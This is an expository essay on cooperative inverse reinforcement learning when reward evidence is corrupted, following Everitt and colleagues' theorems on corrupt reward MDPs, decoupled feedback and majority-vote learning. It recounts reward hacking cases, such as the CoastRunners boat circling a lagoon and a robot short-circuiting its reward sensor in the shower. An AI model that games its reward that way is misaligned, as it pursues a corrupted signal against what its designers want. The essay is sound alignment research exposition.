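# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under corrupted rewards: how far its evidence reaches and whether decoupled feedback protects it

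## What CIRL is and how reward information becomes corrupt

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and a robot working together, set up as a two-player game. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, with or without a body. Both players receive the same reward, which follows the human's preferences, but the robot doesn't know those preferences at the start and has to infer them from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed CIRL as a formal version of the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's objective match what people want. Later papers often call the model an assistance game, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent.

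In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and the machine maximises it, including any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A CIRL robot has no fixed reward function to exploit, but it still needs information about the reward, and that information can be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a CIRL robot may systematically misread what a person does in one place, and so come to value that place far too highly.

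### Decision processes and regret

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent acting step by step in a changing world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. For a household robot, a state might record which room the robot is in and whether the dishes are clean, and an action might be moving to the next room or loading the dishwasher. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

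A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. The agent needs this history to learn the transition and reward functions, but if it already knows them, it can choose actions from the current state alone. Most models also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the total reward. The best policy has the highest expected total.

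Everitt and colleagues define an agent's regret as the difference between the reward it collects and the reward collected by an agent that knew the environment from the start. If the informed agent would collect 80 over a hundred steps and the learning agent collects 50, the learning agent's regret is 30. An agent that learns well loses little reward after the early steps, so its regret per step shrinks towards zero, whereas one that settles on a wrong idea keeps losing reward at the same rate for as long as it runs.

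### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way: it starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour serves. The inference needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three most common ones, which are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Optimality means that the person always picks a best action. Boltzmann rationality allows for slips, and makes costly slips rarer than cheap ones:

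P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, and Q is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. Skalse and Abate consider all three models misspecified, since the real relation between what people want and what they do is much more complex.

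Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in plain IRL as a route to value alignment. The first is that a robot that adopted the human's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching someone get their morning coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective that the human gets coffee. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there to learn, and this rules out teaching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee can teach it better by showing it where the spare supplies are than by brewing one quick cup in front of it.

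### The CIRL game

CIRL deals with both faults by putting the person and the robot into one game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple,

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S, the set of world states
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions
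- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which (θ) describes what this human wants and stays fixed throughout the game
- R, the shared reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ
- P₀, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know
- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human learns θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did, and the game moves to its next state. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses the same tuple, but the human acts first within each step and the robot sees that action before choosing its own. The reward counts towards the robot's score, but the robot never observes it. The robot may therefore be unsure how well it did even at the end of the game,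 as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019).

An example in the 2016 paper shows why the human has a reason to teach the robot. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her about 4 on the robot's. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is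 exactly 0.5.

### One update and what it assumes

The robot learns by Bayes' rule. Imagine a household robot that can heat one room before the evening. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person values the kitchen at 1 and the study at 0, or the reverse. The person, standing in the hall, walks into the kitchen. With β = 2, the Boltzmann model gives someone who prefers the kitchen a probability of e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, of making that choice. Someone who prefers the study would make it with probability 0.12. The robot's new belief that she prefers the kitchen is

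(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

and a second walk into the kitchen raises it to 0.98. The robot heats the kitchen.

Every number in that fraction depends on an assumption. The human has to know θ, or her choice would carry no information about it. The robot has to see her action correctly, because the rule uses the action the robot registers, even if she did something else. The prior has to give the true θ a probability above zero. If the designers had given the kitchen hypothesis a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero however often she walked into the kitchen.

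CIRL also assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes this with an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this argument, if some human values are incommensurable, no single utility function describes what a person wants, so a robot trying to work out which function she has is looking for something that doesn't exist. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), Shah and colleagues raised another objection in 2020, arguing that people will not reliably play their part of an optimal joint policy. They asked instead how a robot should respond to whatever policy the human follows.

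Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), even though each player's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. A POMDP is an MDP with a single agent that cannot see the full state and acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. In the reduction, a coordinator who sees only what both players see gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The hidden state is a pair of world state and θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The problem is still hard to solve because there are so many possible rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,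 Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) calculated that the coordinator has |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|, options. In their cooking example each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing, so two recipes give 64 options and ten would give more than four million. They cut the number to |Aᴿ|, here four, by working out the human's best response within the planning step. Lazarski and Fisac still judge planning over beliefs to be generally too slow for a robot to do while it works.

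### True reward, observed reward and the corruption function

Since a CIRL robot acts on its belief about θ, anything that falsifies the belief also misdirects the robot. In their 2017 paper Everitt and colleagues built a general model of such errors, for ordinary reinforcement learners as well as for CIRL. They separate the true reward of a state, Ṙ(s), which is what the state is really worth, from the observed reward, R̂(s), which is what the agent's evidence indicates. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

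R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript in C_s shows that the function may differ from state to state. In an uncorrupted state, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) adds this function to an MDP, giving ⟨S, A, ℛ, T, Ṙ, C⟩, where ℛ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. The agent typically knows neither Ṙ nor C. It sees R̂, but its performance depends on Ṙ. If Ġₜ(π) is the expected sum of true rewards that a policy π collects up to time t, the regret of π is the maximum of Ġₜ(π′) − Ġₜ(π) over all policies π′.

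Unlike noise, the false reward from a corrupt state in a CRMDP is the same on every visit, so returning to the state gives the learner no new information. By contrast, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies a learner that receives, at each time step, an arbitrary reward with some fixed probability and an ordinary reward otherwise. If that probability is small, most rewards from any given state are sound, and the learner can correct for the bad ones by returning often.

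OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In CRMDP terms, the corruption function leaves the reward unchanged on most of the course and raises it in the lagoon, where the true reward is 0.

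Everitt and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a faulty sensor. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The corruption function for the shower maps every true reward to 1. Suppose the true reward in the shower is 0 and the robot could have earned 0.8 per step by cleaning. After 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 80, even though it observed a reward of 1 at every step.

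A CIRL robot has no reward sensor to short-circuit, so their example for CIRL corrupts how the robot reads the human's actions. The robot systematically misreads what its supervisor does in a certain state, takes the action as a sign that the supervisor likes to stay there, and concludes that the state is much more desirable than it is. The reward the robot infers plays the role of the observed reward. In the household, low sun through the study window might blind the camera, so that whenever the person gets up to go to the kitchen, the robot registers her as staying. With the same β as before, each misreading multiplies the odds in favour of the study by e², or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the robot assigns the study a probability of more than 99.99 percent after five misreadings, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly to each action it registers.

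### Three sources of error

The same equation describes all of these examples, but errors about reward have different sources, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

The camera in the sunlit study is an example of false perception, or sensory corruption. The error depends on the state from which the robot observes. Everitt and colleagues think it plausible that designers can keep some states free of this error, such as the laboratory where they built the robot, and that most other states are free of it too. If so, a robot that can learn about the study from other states, which they call decoupled feedback, has a chance of finding the error.

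Reward information can also be corrupted when the robot sees the human correctly but she acts by mistake. Suppose the person stays in the study because she has forgotten that dinner is in the kitchen. A better camera or vantage point will not help, because the misleading action really happened. The robot cannot distinguish this from false perception, since its record shows her staying in the study in both cases. Everitt and colleagues mention people who systematically choose badly in some situations, and say that this kind of corruption probably needs different assumptions from the sensory kind. The method of Malik and colleagues accepts any model in which the person's choices depend on her Q-values, so the robot can allow for her errors if the model describes them correctly. The model's accuracy seems to matter a great deal. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct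 model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality, and finds that using the wrong model did far more damage than the differences between types of irrationality.

Designers can also build the error in, through a wrong prior, a wrong written reward or a wrong model of how people choose. In the boat race, for example, the agent read its score correctly, but the score was a poor statement of what the designers wanted. In CIRL, the same kind of error can be in P₀ or in the form of R. If the designers listed only the kitchen and the study, and the person wants to spend the evening in the garden, the robot will never learn this, however long it watches. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the general point that with an incorrect prior or reward function, the robot's belief does not converge on the truth, and it can then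 do harm by departing from human instructions. A wrong model of the human can do similar damage even when the person chooses sensibly from what she can see and the robot observes her choice correctly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive package with flashy wrapping because she could not properly assess a cheaper one that holds more peanuts. The robot assumes that she saw both, and infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

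CIRL's general answer to such errors is to have the robot maximise the true reward and use what it observes only as evidence about that reward. The boat agent, by contrast, maximised the number it received, so it favoured inflated numbers. Some researchers extend the idea to written rewards, which the robot also treats as evidence. Such a robot gains nothing from evidence that it knows to be false. Everitt and colleagues reported in 2017, from informal discussion at conferences, that AI safety researchers disagreed about how much this helps. Some argued that CIRL agents are not vulnerable to reward corruption, because they have no incentive to corrupt their own evidence. Others answered that a CIRL agent sees only a function of the reward, namely the human's action or policy, and is as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner. The robot in the sunlit study had no incentive to deceive itself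 and still heats the wrong room, which leaves open whether treating observations as evidence protects it.

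## Theorems on when the true reward can be learned

Everitt and colleagues proved theorems about corrupt reward MDPs (CRMDPs) and applied them to CIRL. In an ordinary CRMDP, the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no agent can be sure of learning the true reward. An agent that treats its observations as evidence of the true reward can do as badly as one that assumes they are correct. If the agent can learn about each state from many other states, a majority vote can outweigh the false observations.

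### The No Free Lunch theorem

An agent's regret depends on which environment it is in. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent starts out knowing only that its environment belongs to a class 𝓜 of CRMDPs, which share their states and actions but may differ in transition function, true reward and corruption function. A policy's worst-case regret is the largest regret it has in any member of 𝓜.

The No Free Lunch theorem applies when the class is as wide as possible, so that any true reward function may occur together with any corruption function. The possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. For every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

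Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(𝓜, π′, s₀, t)

In words, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. The mirror image has the true reward Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel in what the agent sees:

C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

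Since both environments produce the same observations, the agent behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true reward of r at some step in one, it earns 1 − r at that step in the other, so its two totals after t steps add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original environment, and let G be the agent's total there. Its regret in the original is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m and the agent earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original environment, and choosing the original environment to make this regret as large as possible gives the theorem.

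In the earlier example of the robot in the shower, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 0.8 for cleaning. In the mirror image, the shower is worth 1 and cleaning only 0.2. If the robot spends 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 80 in the original and 0 in the mirror image. If it spends them cleaning, its regret is 0 in the original and 80 in the mirror image. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 40 in both, which is the lowest regret it can guarantee for this pair. Watching for longer would not help, because the two environments always produce the same observations.

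Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising because observed rewards have no connection with true ones if any corruption function is possible. They conclude that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about corruption. This claim is slightly stronger than the inequality, which allows policies to differ by a factor of two.

A later impossibility theorem concerns maximising a wrong reward rather than learning the right one. Skalse and colleagues proved it in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. Two reward functions are called unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. If the set of available policies is large enough (technically, if it contains an open set), two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only when they are equivalent. Designers therefore cannot count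 on a nearly correct reward being safe to maximise. If the set of policies is finite, then under a mild condition every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

### An agent that maximises the true reward

To get beyond the No Free Lunch theorem, Everitt and colleagues limit how much corruption there can be. They divide the states into a safe set S_safe, where observations are always true, and a risky set S_risky, in which at most q states are corrupt. They also consider requiring the observed reward to stay within some small ε of the true reward, but this fails in every example that motivated them, since the shower and the boat race have a high observed reward and a true reward at or near zero.

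Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy, so that a failure cannot be due to difficult surroundings. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them, for example, have a true reward of at least 0.5. Everitt and colleagues say that agents can rarely stay wherever they like in practice, but making the task easier strengthens a negative result.

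They then compare two idealised agents, each with a belief b that gives every environment μ in the class a positive probability. Their names are the RL agent and the CR agent (for "corrupt reward"):

- The RL agent chooses the policy that maximises Σ b(μ) Ĝₜ(μ, π), its expected total of observed reward.
- The CR agent chooses the policy that maximises Σ b(μ) Ġₜ(μ, π), its expected total of true reward.

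If the CR agent learns that a state with a high observed reward is probably corrupt, it stays away, while the RL agent goes there anyway.

Everitt and colleagues regard CIRL as a way to build CR agents, since the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game also pursues the true reward and treats what it sees as evidence. But the original CIRL robot assumes that it sees the human's actions correctly, whereas the CR agent allows for false observations by giving some probability to every corruption function in the class.

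Even this cautious agent can fail. Theorem 16 in the paper shows that for any number of risky states, as long as q is at least 2, there is a class of easy environments with limited corruption in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

1 − 1/|S_risky|

per step, where 1 would be a total loss. (The shorter conference version by Everitt and colleagues has |S| in place of |S_risky|, but the full proof uses the number of risky states.)

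The proof again uses two environments that look alike. Take a house with four risky rooms, where the agent can move from any room to any other in one step:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if A and D are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The agent visits every room and then stays in the one with the highest expected true reward. Suppose it chooses D, which is a good choice if no room is corrupt. If A and D are corrupt, it earns 0.25 per step forever, while an informed agent earns 1 per step in A, so its regret is 0.75 per step. If its prior led it to prefer B or C instead, it would lose the same amount in a house where that room and A were corrupt. If it preferred A, it would lose 0.75 per step in the house with no corruption. The construction needs two corrupt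 rooms because the assumption of an easy environment requires good rooms to be common. If only D were corrupt and worth 0.25, half of the rooms would have the lowest reward, which violates that assumption.

With a hundred risky rooms, the regret rises to 0.99 per step, even though the number of corrupt rooms stays at two. Safe rooms do not help, because under ordinary feedback each gives information only about itself. The proof assigns every safe room the lowest reward, so the agent cannot avoid this regret by staying in one.

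The theorem's one condition on the CR agent's prior is that, in at least one environment, some state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet this condition, though some very uniform ones do not.

Theorem 16 is a worst-case result about a specially constructed class. By definition, the CR agent has the lowest possible regret on average over its own prior, so it will usually do well if corruption of the kind in the last column is rare and the prior reflects this. But the theorem shows that aiming at the true reward is not enough by itself to protect an agent. After its tour of the house, the CR agent has only one observation about each room and no way to check it. An agent that chooses at random among the states with high observed rewards can guarantee lower regret under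 the same assumptions, without trying to infer the true reward.

### Decoupled feedback

Everitt and colleagues trace the failure to what they call self-observation: the agent learns about a state only while it is there. If the shower distorts the reward sensor, every reading about the shower comes from the distorted sensor. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction. They define a CRMDP with decoupled feedback as a tuple

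⟨S, A, ℛ, T, Ṙ, {R̂_s}⟩

in which each state s has its own observed reward function R̂_s. When the agent is in s, it sees a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩. The state s′ is drawn at random and may be different from s, and R̂_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as it appears from s. If s offers no information about s′, the agent sees a blank, written #. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which R̂_s(s′) is blank whenever s′ differs from s.

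Human actions, stories and human evaluations can provide decoupled feedback. If a person in the hall chooses the kitchen over the study, a robot in the hall learns something about both rooms without being in either. A story can describe places the robot has never visited, and a supervisor in the laboratory can tell it the value of standing in the shower.

The limit on corruption has to change with the definition. It now requires that for every safe state s, and for all but at most q of the risky ones, R̂_s(s′) is either equal to Ṙ(s′) or blank, whatever s′ is. "Corrupt" therefore now describes the state from which the robot observes. If low sun blinds the camera in the study, everything the robot sees from the study may be false, but what it learns about the study from the hall is still true.

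This assumption suits sensory errors better than human ones. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the study is cold and avoids it wherever she is. Her error then depends on the room she is judging, so the robot gets the same false evidence from every room, and all of them would have to be counted in q.

Their Example 18 compares ordinary and decoupled feedback in a world with two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Under ordinary feedback, it sees a reward of 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. Under decoupled feedback, it sees both states' rewards from each state, and both times it sees 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂. The agent can reject any of the four possible true reward functions that would require both states to be corrupt.

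| True rewards of (s₁, s₂) | Corrupt states required under ordinary feedback | Corrupt states required under decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | s₂ | both |
| (0, 1) | none | none |
| (1, 0) | both | both |
| (1, 1) | s₁ | both |

Ordinary feedback rules out only (1, 0). Three possibilities remain, so the agent cannot be sure that s₂ is better than s₁. Decoupled feedback leaves only (0, 1), because any other possibility would make the observations from both states false.

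The observations in this example happen to agree. Suppose instead that the rewards look like (0, 1) from s₁ and like (1, 1) from s₂. One of the two states must be corrupt, but the agent cannot tell which, so both (0, 1) and (1, 1) remain possible. The agent doesn't learn the reward of s₁, but s₂ is worth 1 in either case, so it can go there and lose nothing.

### Learning by majority vote

Theorem 19 gives a condition under which the agent doesn't depend on such luck. The observation set of a state s′, written S_obs(s′), contains all the states from which the agent can see the reward of s′. Suppose that corruption is limited as above and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The true reward function is then learnable in a finite expected number of steps if, for every s′, at least one of these holds:

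- S_obs(s′) contains a safe state.
- S_obs(s′) contains more than 2q states.

In the proof, if the agent observes s′ from a state it knows to be safe, it can trust the reward it observes. Otherwise it collects one observation of s′ from each state in the observation set and takes the most common value. At most q of these observations are false, so with at least 2q + 1 in total, at least q + 1 are true. The true ones all equal Ṙ(s′), so this is the most common value even if the false ones all agree with each other. For q = 3, the agent needs seven states to observe from, and in the worst case four observations are true and three are false.

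The two-state example does not meet this condition, because each state has two observers and q = 1 requires three. With a third observer, a two-to-one majority would settle any disagreement.

Everitt and colleagues expect human evaluations to meet the condition because a supervisor can judge any situation while the robot is in a safe state, such as in the laboratory. They expect stories to meet it because stories can be about almost anything and a robot can hear them in many places.

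### How long the learning takes

The agent has to see every state s′ from every state s that offers information about s′. The time this takes depends on the diameter D, the expected number of steps an agent taking the best route needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart. Everitt and colleagues bound the time for an agent that knows nothing about the layout and walks at random.

From anywhere, the best route to s takes D steps or fewer on average, so by Markov's inequality it arrives within 2D steps at least half of the time. A random walker takes the same 2D actions with probability 1/|A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions. In each stretch of 2D steps it therefore reaches s with probability at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)), and its expected time to get there is at most 4D|A|^(2D). On each visit to s it sees one randomly drawn state, so it needs |S| visits on average to see a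 particular s′. There are |S|² pairs of states, which gives a total of at most

N = 4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

expected steps. For a small world with 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, this is 20 × 4¹⁰ × 1,000, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ steps. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need about 66 years.

This number is so large mostly because the robot walks without knowing the routes. If it knew them, it could reach any room in about five steps, and the same calculation would give fewer than 6,000 steps, or ten minutes. The bound proves that the learning time is finite, but it doesn't estimate how long a sensible robot would take.

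Theorem 20 carries the result over to the CR agent. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, its average regret per step goes to zero:

lim (t → ∞) Reg(𝓜, π_CR, s₀, t) / t = 0

The proof does not analyse the CR agent's behaviour directly. It starts with a simpler agent, which walks at random until it has learned Ṙ and then switches to UCRL2, an existing algorithm with a proven regret bound for MDPs whose rewards are not corrupt. Until time t this agent's regret is at most

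N + c · D · |S| · √(t · |A| · log t) + √t

where c is a constant of about 42. The first term covers the random walk, at a loss of at most 1 per step. The last covers the small chance, 1/√t, that UCRL2 fails. All three terms grow more slowly than t, so the average regret vanishes. The CR agent, by definition, has the lowest expected regret under its belief b. If it kept losing reward at a constant rate in some environment with positive probability under b, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the simpler agent, which is impossible.

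The guarantee is about the very long run. In the small world above, the bound permits a total loss for the first 2.1 × 10¹⁰ steps, and after 10¹² steps it still permits an average regret of about 0.04 per step. The theorem also weights early and late rewards equally, while CIRL games usually discount later rewards. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first hundred steps carry less than 0.003 percent of the total weight, so a robot with that discount factor has little reason to spend a long time checking its evidence.

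The proof also requires b to assign the true environment a positive probability. A CIRL robot that rules out false observations from the start doesn't meet this requirement when its camera fails, however many rooms it could learn from, so decoupled feedback helps only a robot that allows for false observations.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 19 gives a sufficient condition, but Everitt and colleagues remark that slightly weaker conditions would do if the agent identified corrupt states step by step and excluded them from the vote. This works only if other observations reveal which states are corrupt. Suppose that q = 1, and that the robot can judge the study only from the hall and the landing, which give opposite answers. If the hall has also produced a false observation about the kitchen, and observations from several other rooms have shown it to be false, the robot knows that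 the hall is corrupt and can trust the landing. If the hall is wrong only about the study, the robot can't tell which of the two is corrupt.

By the same reasoning, the condition cannot be relaxed if the class allows every pattern of up to q corrupt states. Suppose that only risky states, and at most 2q of them, give information about some state. The robot might then see one value from half of these observers and a different value from the rest, and either half could be corrupt. The class therefore contains environments in which no agent can learn the whole of Ṙ. An agent may still act well in some of them, as in the two-state world where s₂ was the better choice under both remaining possibilities.

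The designers have to supply the number q. If they set it too low, the robot can accept a false value without any sign of trouble. Suppose they assume that at most one room is corrupt, and the robot judges the study from three rooms, two of which get the same blinding sun. The false value wins the vote two to one, and the robot treats it as proven. Observations can show that q is too low, since two rooms that contradict each other cannot both be sound, but they can never show that q is high enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that the No Free Lunch theorem carries over to decoupled feedback because a world with no corrupt states can look exactly like one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

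If the designers set q high to be safe, the condition becomes hard to meet. In a world of 1,000 states of which up to 50 may be corrupt, every state without a safe observer needs at least 101 observers. The vote itself doesn't require this many, because a vote about the study goes wrong only if too many of the study's own observers are corrupt. Nine observers are enough if at most four of them are corrupt.

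Whether such a local limit is reasonable depends on how corruption is spread. If each state independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more of nine observers are corrupt is about 1 in 30,000. If corruption comes in clusters, all nine may be corrupt at once. Clusters seem likely for sensory errors, because neighbouring rooms may share the same sunlight and the robot carries the same camera into all of them.

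The model also treats feedback as a statement of how much a state is worth, which human actions don't provide. When the person walks from the hall to the kitchen, she shows that she prefers the kitchen to the other places she could have gone, but not how much the kitchen is worth. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that adding the same amount to every state's reward changes none of an agent's decisions, so decisions cannot reveal the amount. This ambiguity is harmless in itself, because the robot's best policy doesn't depend on the amount either.

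Other ambiguities are more serious. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers behaviour that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, in an environment with a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities. Even someone who knew this behaviour perfectly could not detect changes to rewards the agent never encounters, or changes known as potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state an arbitrary number, its potential, and adds to each reward the potential of the current state minus the expected potential of the next. Over a whole run these additions cancel out on average, except for the potential of the starting state, so behaviour stays the same even though the rewards of single states may change a great deal. A robot that can do things the person cannot faces different transition probabilities, so the additions may no longer cancel.

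More varied evidence can remove most of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an observer can determine a reward function up to an added constant from the policies of two agents that share it but have suitably different discount rates or transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the observer knows both policies correctly, so it does not address corruption.

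A CIRL robot would have to take the majority vote over comparisons. The argument still works if more than 2q states let the robot see the person choose between the same two rooms, since at most q of those observations can be false. But this is harder to achieve than having more than 2q states that each provide the reward of a single room. Each vote would also need more data. In the model, one observation from an uncorrupted state gives the exact reward, whereas the Boltzmann-rational person in the hall (with β = 2) walks to the room she likes less about one time in eight, so the robot would have to watch her several times from the same place before counting that place's vote.

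*REALab* (2020) brings the formalism closer to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Its corrupt feedback MDP keeps a true reward function for the task but lets the agent's designer choose what feedback the agent learns from, and applies the corruption function to that feedback. The model can therefore represent a corrupted observation of an action as naturally as a corrupted numerical reward.

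Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. The vote relies on both assumptions. A robot that mistakes the study for the hall will count a false observation as coming from a sound room, and a robot whose actions can corrupt further states may push the number of corrupt states above q while it explores. Everitt and colleagues list both cases as open questions, and also ask whether there is a condition that applies directly to a CIRL game, without first translating the game into observation sets.

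Everitt and colleagues work out the observation sets informally from how each kind of agent learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state's reward is observed only from that state, so the sufficient condition for learning the true reward holds only if every state is safe or q = 0, which means no corruption at all. In CIRL the robot also learns about states near the current one, but they expect the observation sets to be too small in many settings. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, failing it does not prove that a CIRL robot will go wrong, so they also constructed a case in which one does.

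## How far a human action informs the robot

In a CIRL game, the robot sees the person act only in the current state, and Everitt and colleagues infer that each action carries reward information essentially only about states within a small number of steps. They reason that an action reveals how the person compares the futures open to her. If she is in the hall and walks to the kitchen when she could have walked to the study, then whatever follows from being in the kitchen must be worth at least as much to her as whatever follows from being in the study. The robot learns little about the hall, where both futures begin, and nothing about a place she can reach equally well from either room, such as a garden equally close to both.

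"A small number of steps" is an unproved judgement. The number of steps determines how many places the robot can learn about a given room from, and so whether true observations can outnumber false ones.

### Four ways of learning about reward

Everitt and colleagues compare CIRL with three other schemes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot receives a number for the state it is in. In learning values from stories, it works out what people care about from news reports, fairy tales, novels and films. In the version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning they consider, a person occasionally gives the robot a careful evaluation of some situation.

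| Scheme | Where the robot can learn about a given state | Can it overcome sensory corruption? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | No, unless nothing is corrupt |
| CIRL | In states a few steps away | A borderline case |
| Learning from stories | Wherever it can receive a story | Yes, by majority vote |
| Semi-supervised learning | Wherever an evaluation can reach it, including the laboratory | Yes, from a safe state |

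They rank learning from stories and semi-supervised learning as the safest, and think both solve the problem under reasonably realistic assumptions. CIRL does better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they consider it unlikely to be a complete solution. They also think ordinary reinforcement learners are often much easier to build than CIRL agents, which may in turn be easier to build than the two safer kinds.

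The ranking covers only errors of perception. A robot that learns from stories might enter a place where every story it receives is about its own greatness, and it could discover the error by listening to stories elsewhere. But if the people who chose the stories were biased, the stories would be biased everywhere, and listening elsewhere would not reveal it.

Everitt and colleagues therefore expect agents with several sources of evidence to be the safest. They compare this with how people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

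### Counting the observers

The majority vote works if the robot can learn about each state from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. How far an action must reach to meet this condition depends on the layout. For example, suppose rooms lie in a row along a corridor, and the person can walk either way or stay where she is. Suppose each action informs the robot about her own room and every room within h steps of it, and no others.

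The robot can then learn about a room in the middle of the corridor from 2h + 1 rooms: the room itself and h rooms on each side. This is more than 2q when h is at least q. A room at the end has neighbours on only one side, so the robot can learn about it from only h + 1 rooms, and h must be at least 2q. With up to three corrupt rooms (q = 3), her actions must reach three steps for rooms in the middle and six for rooms at the ends.

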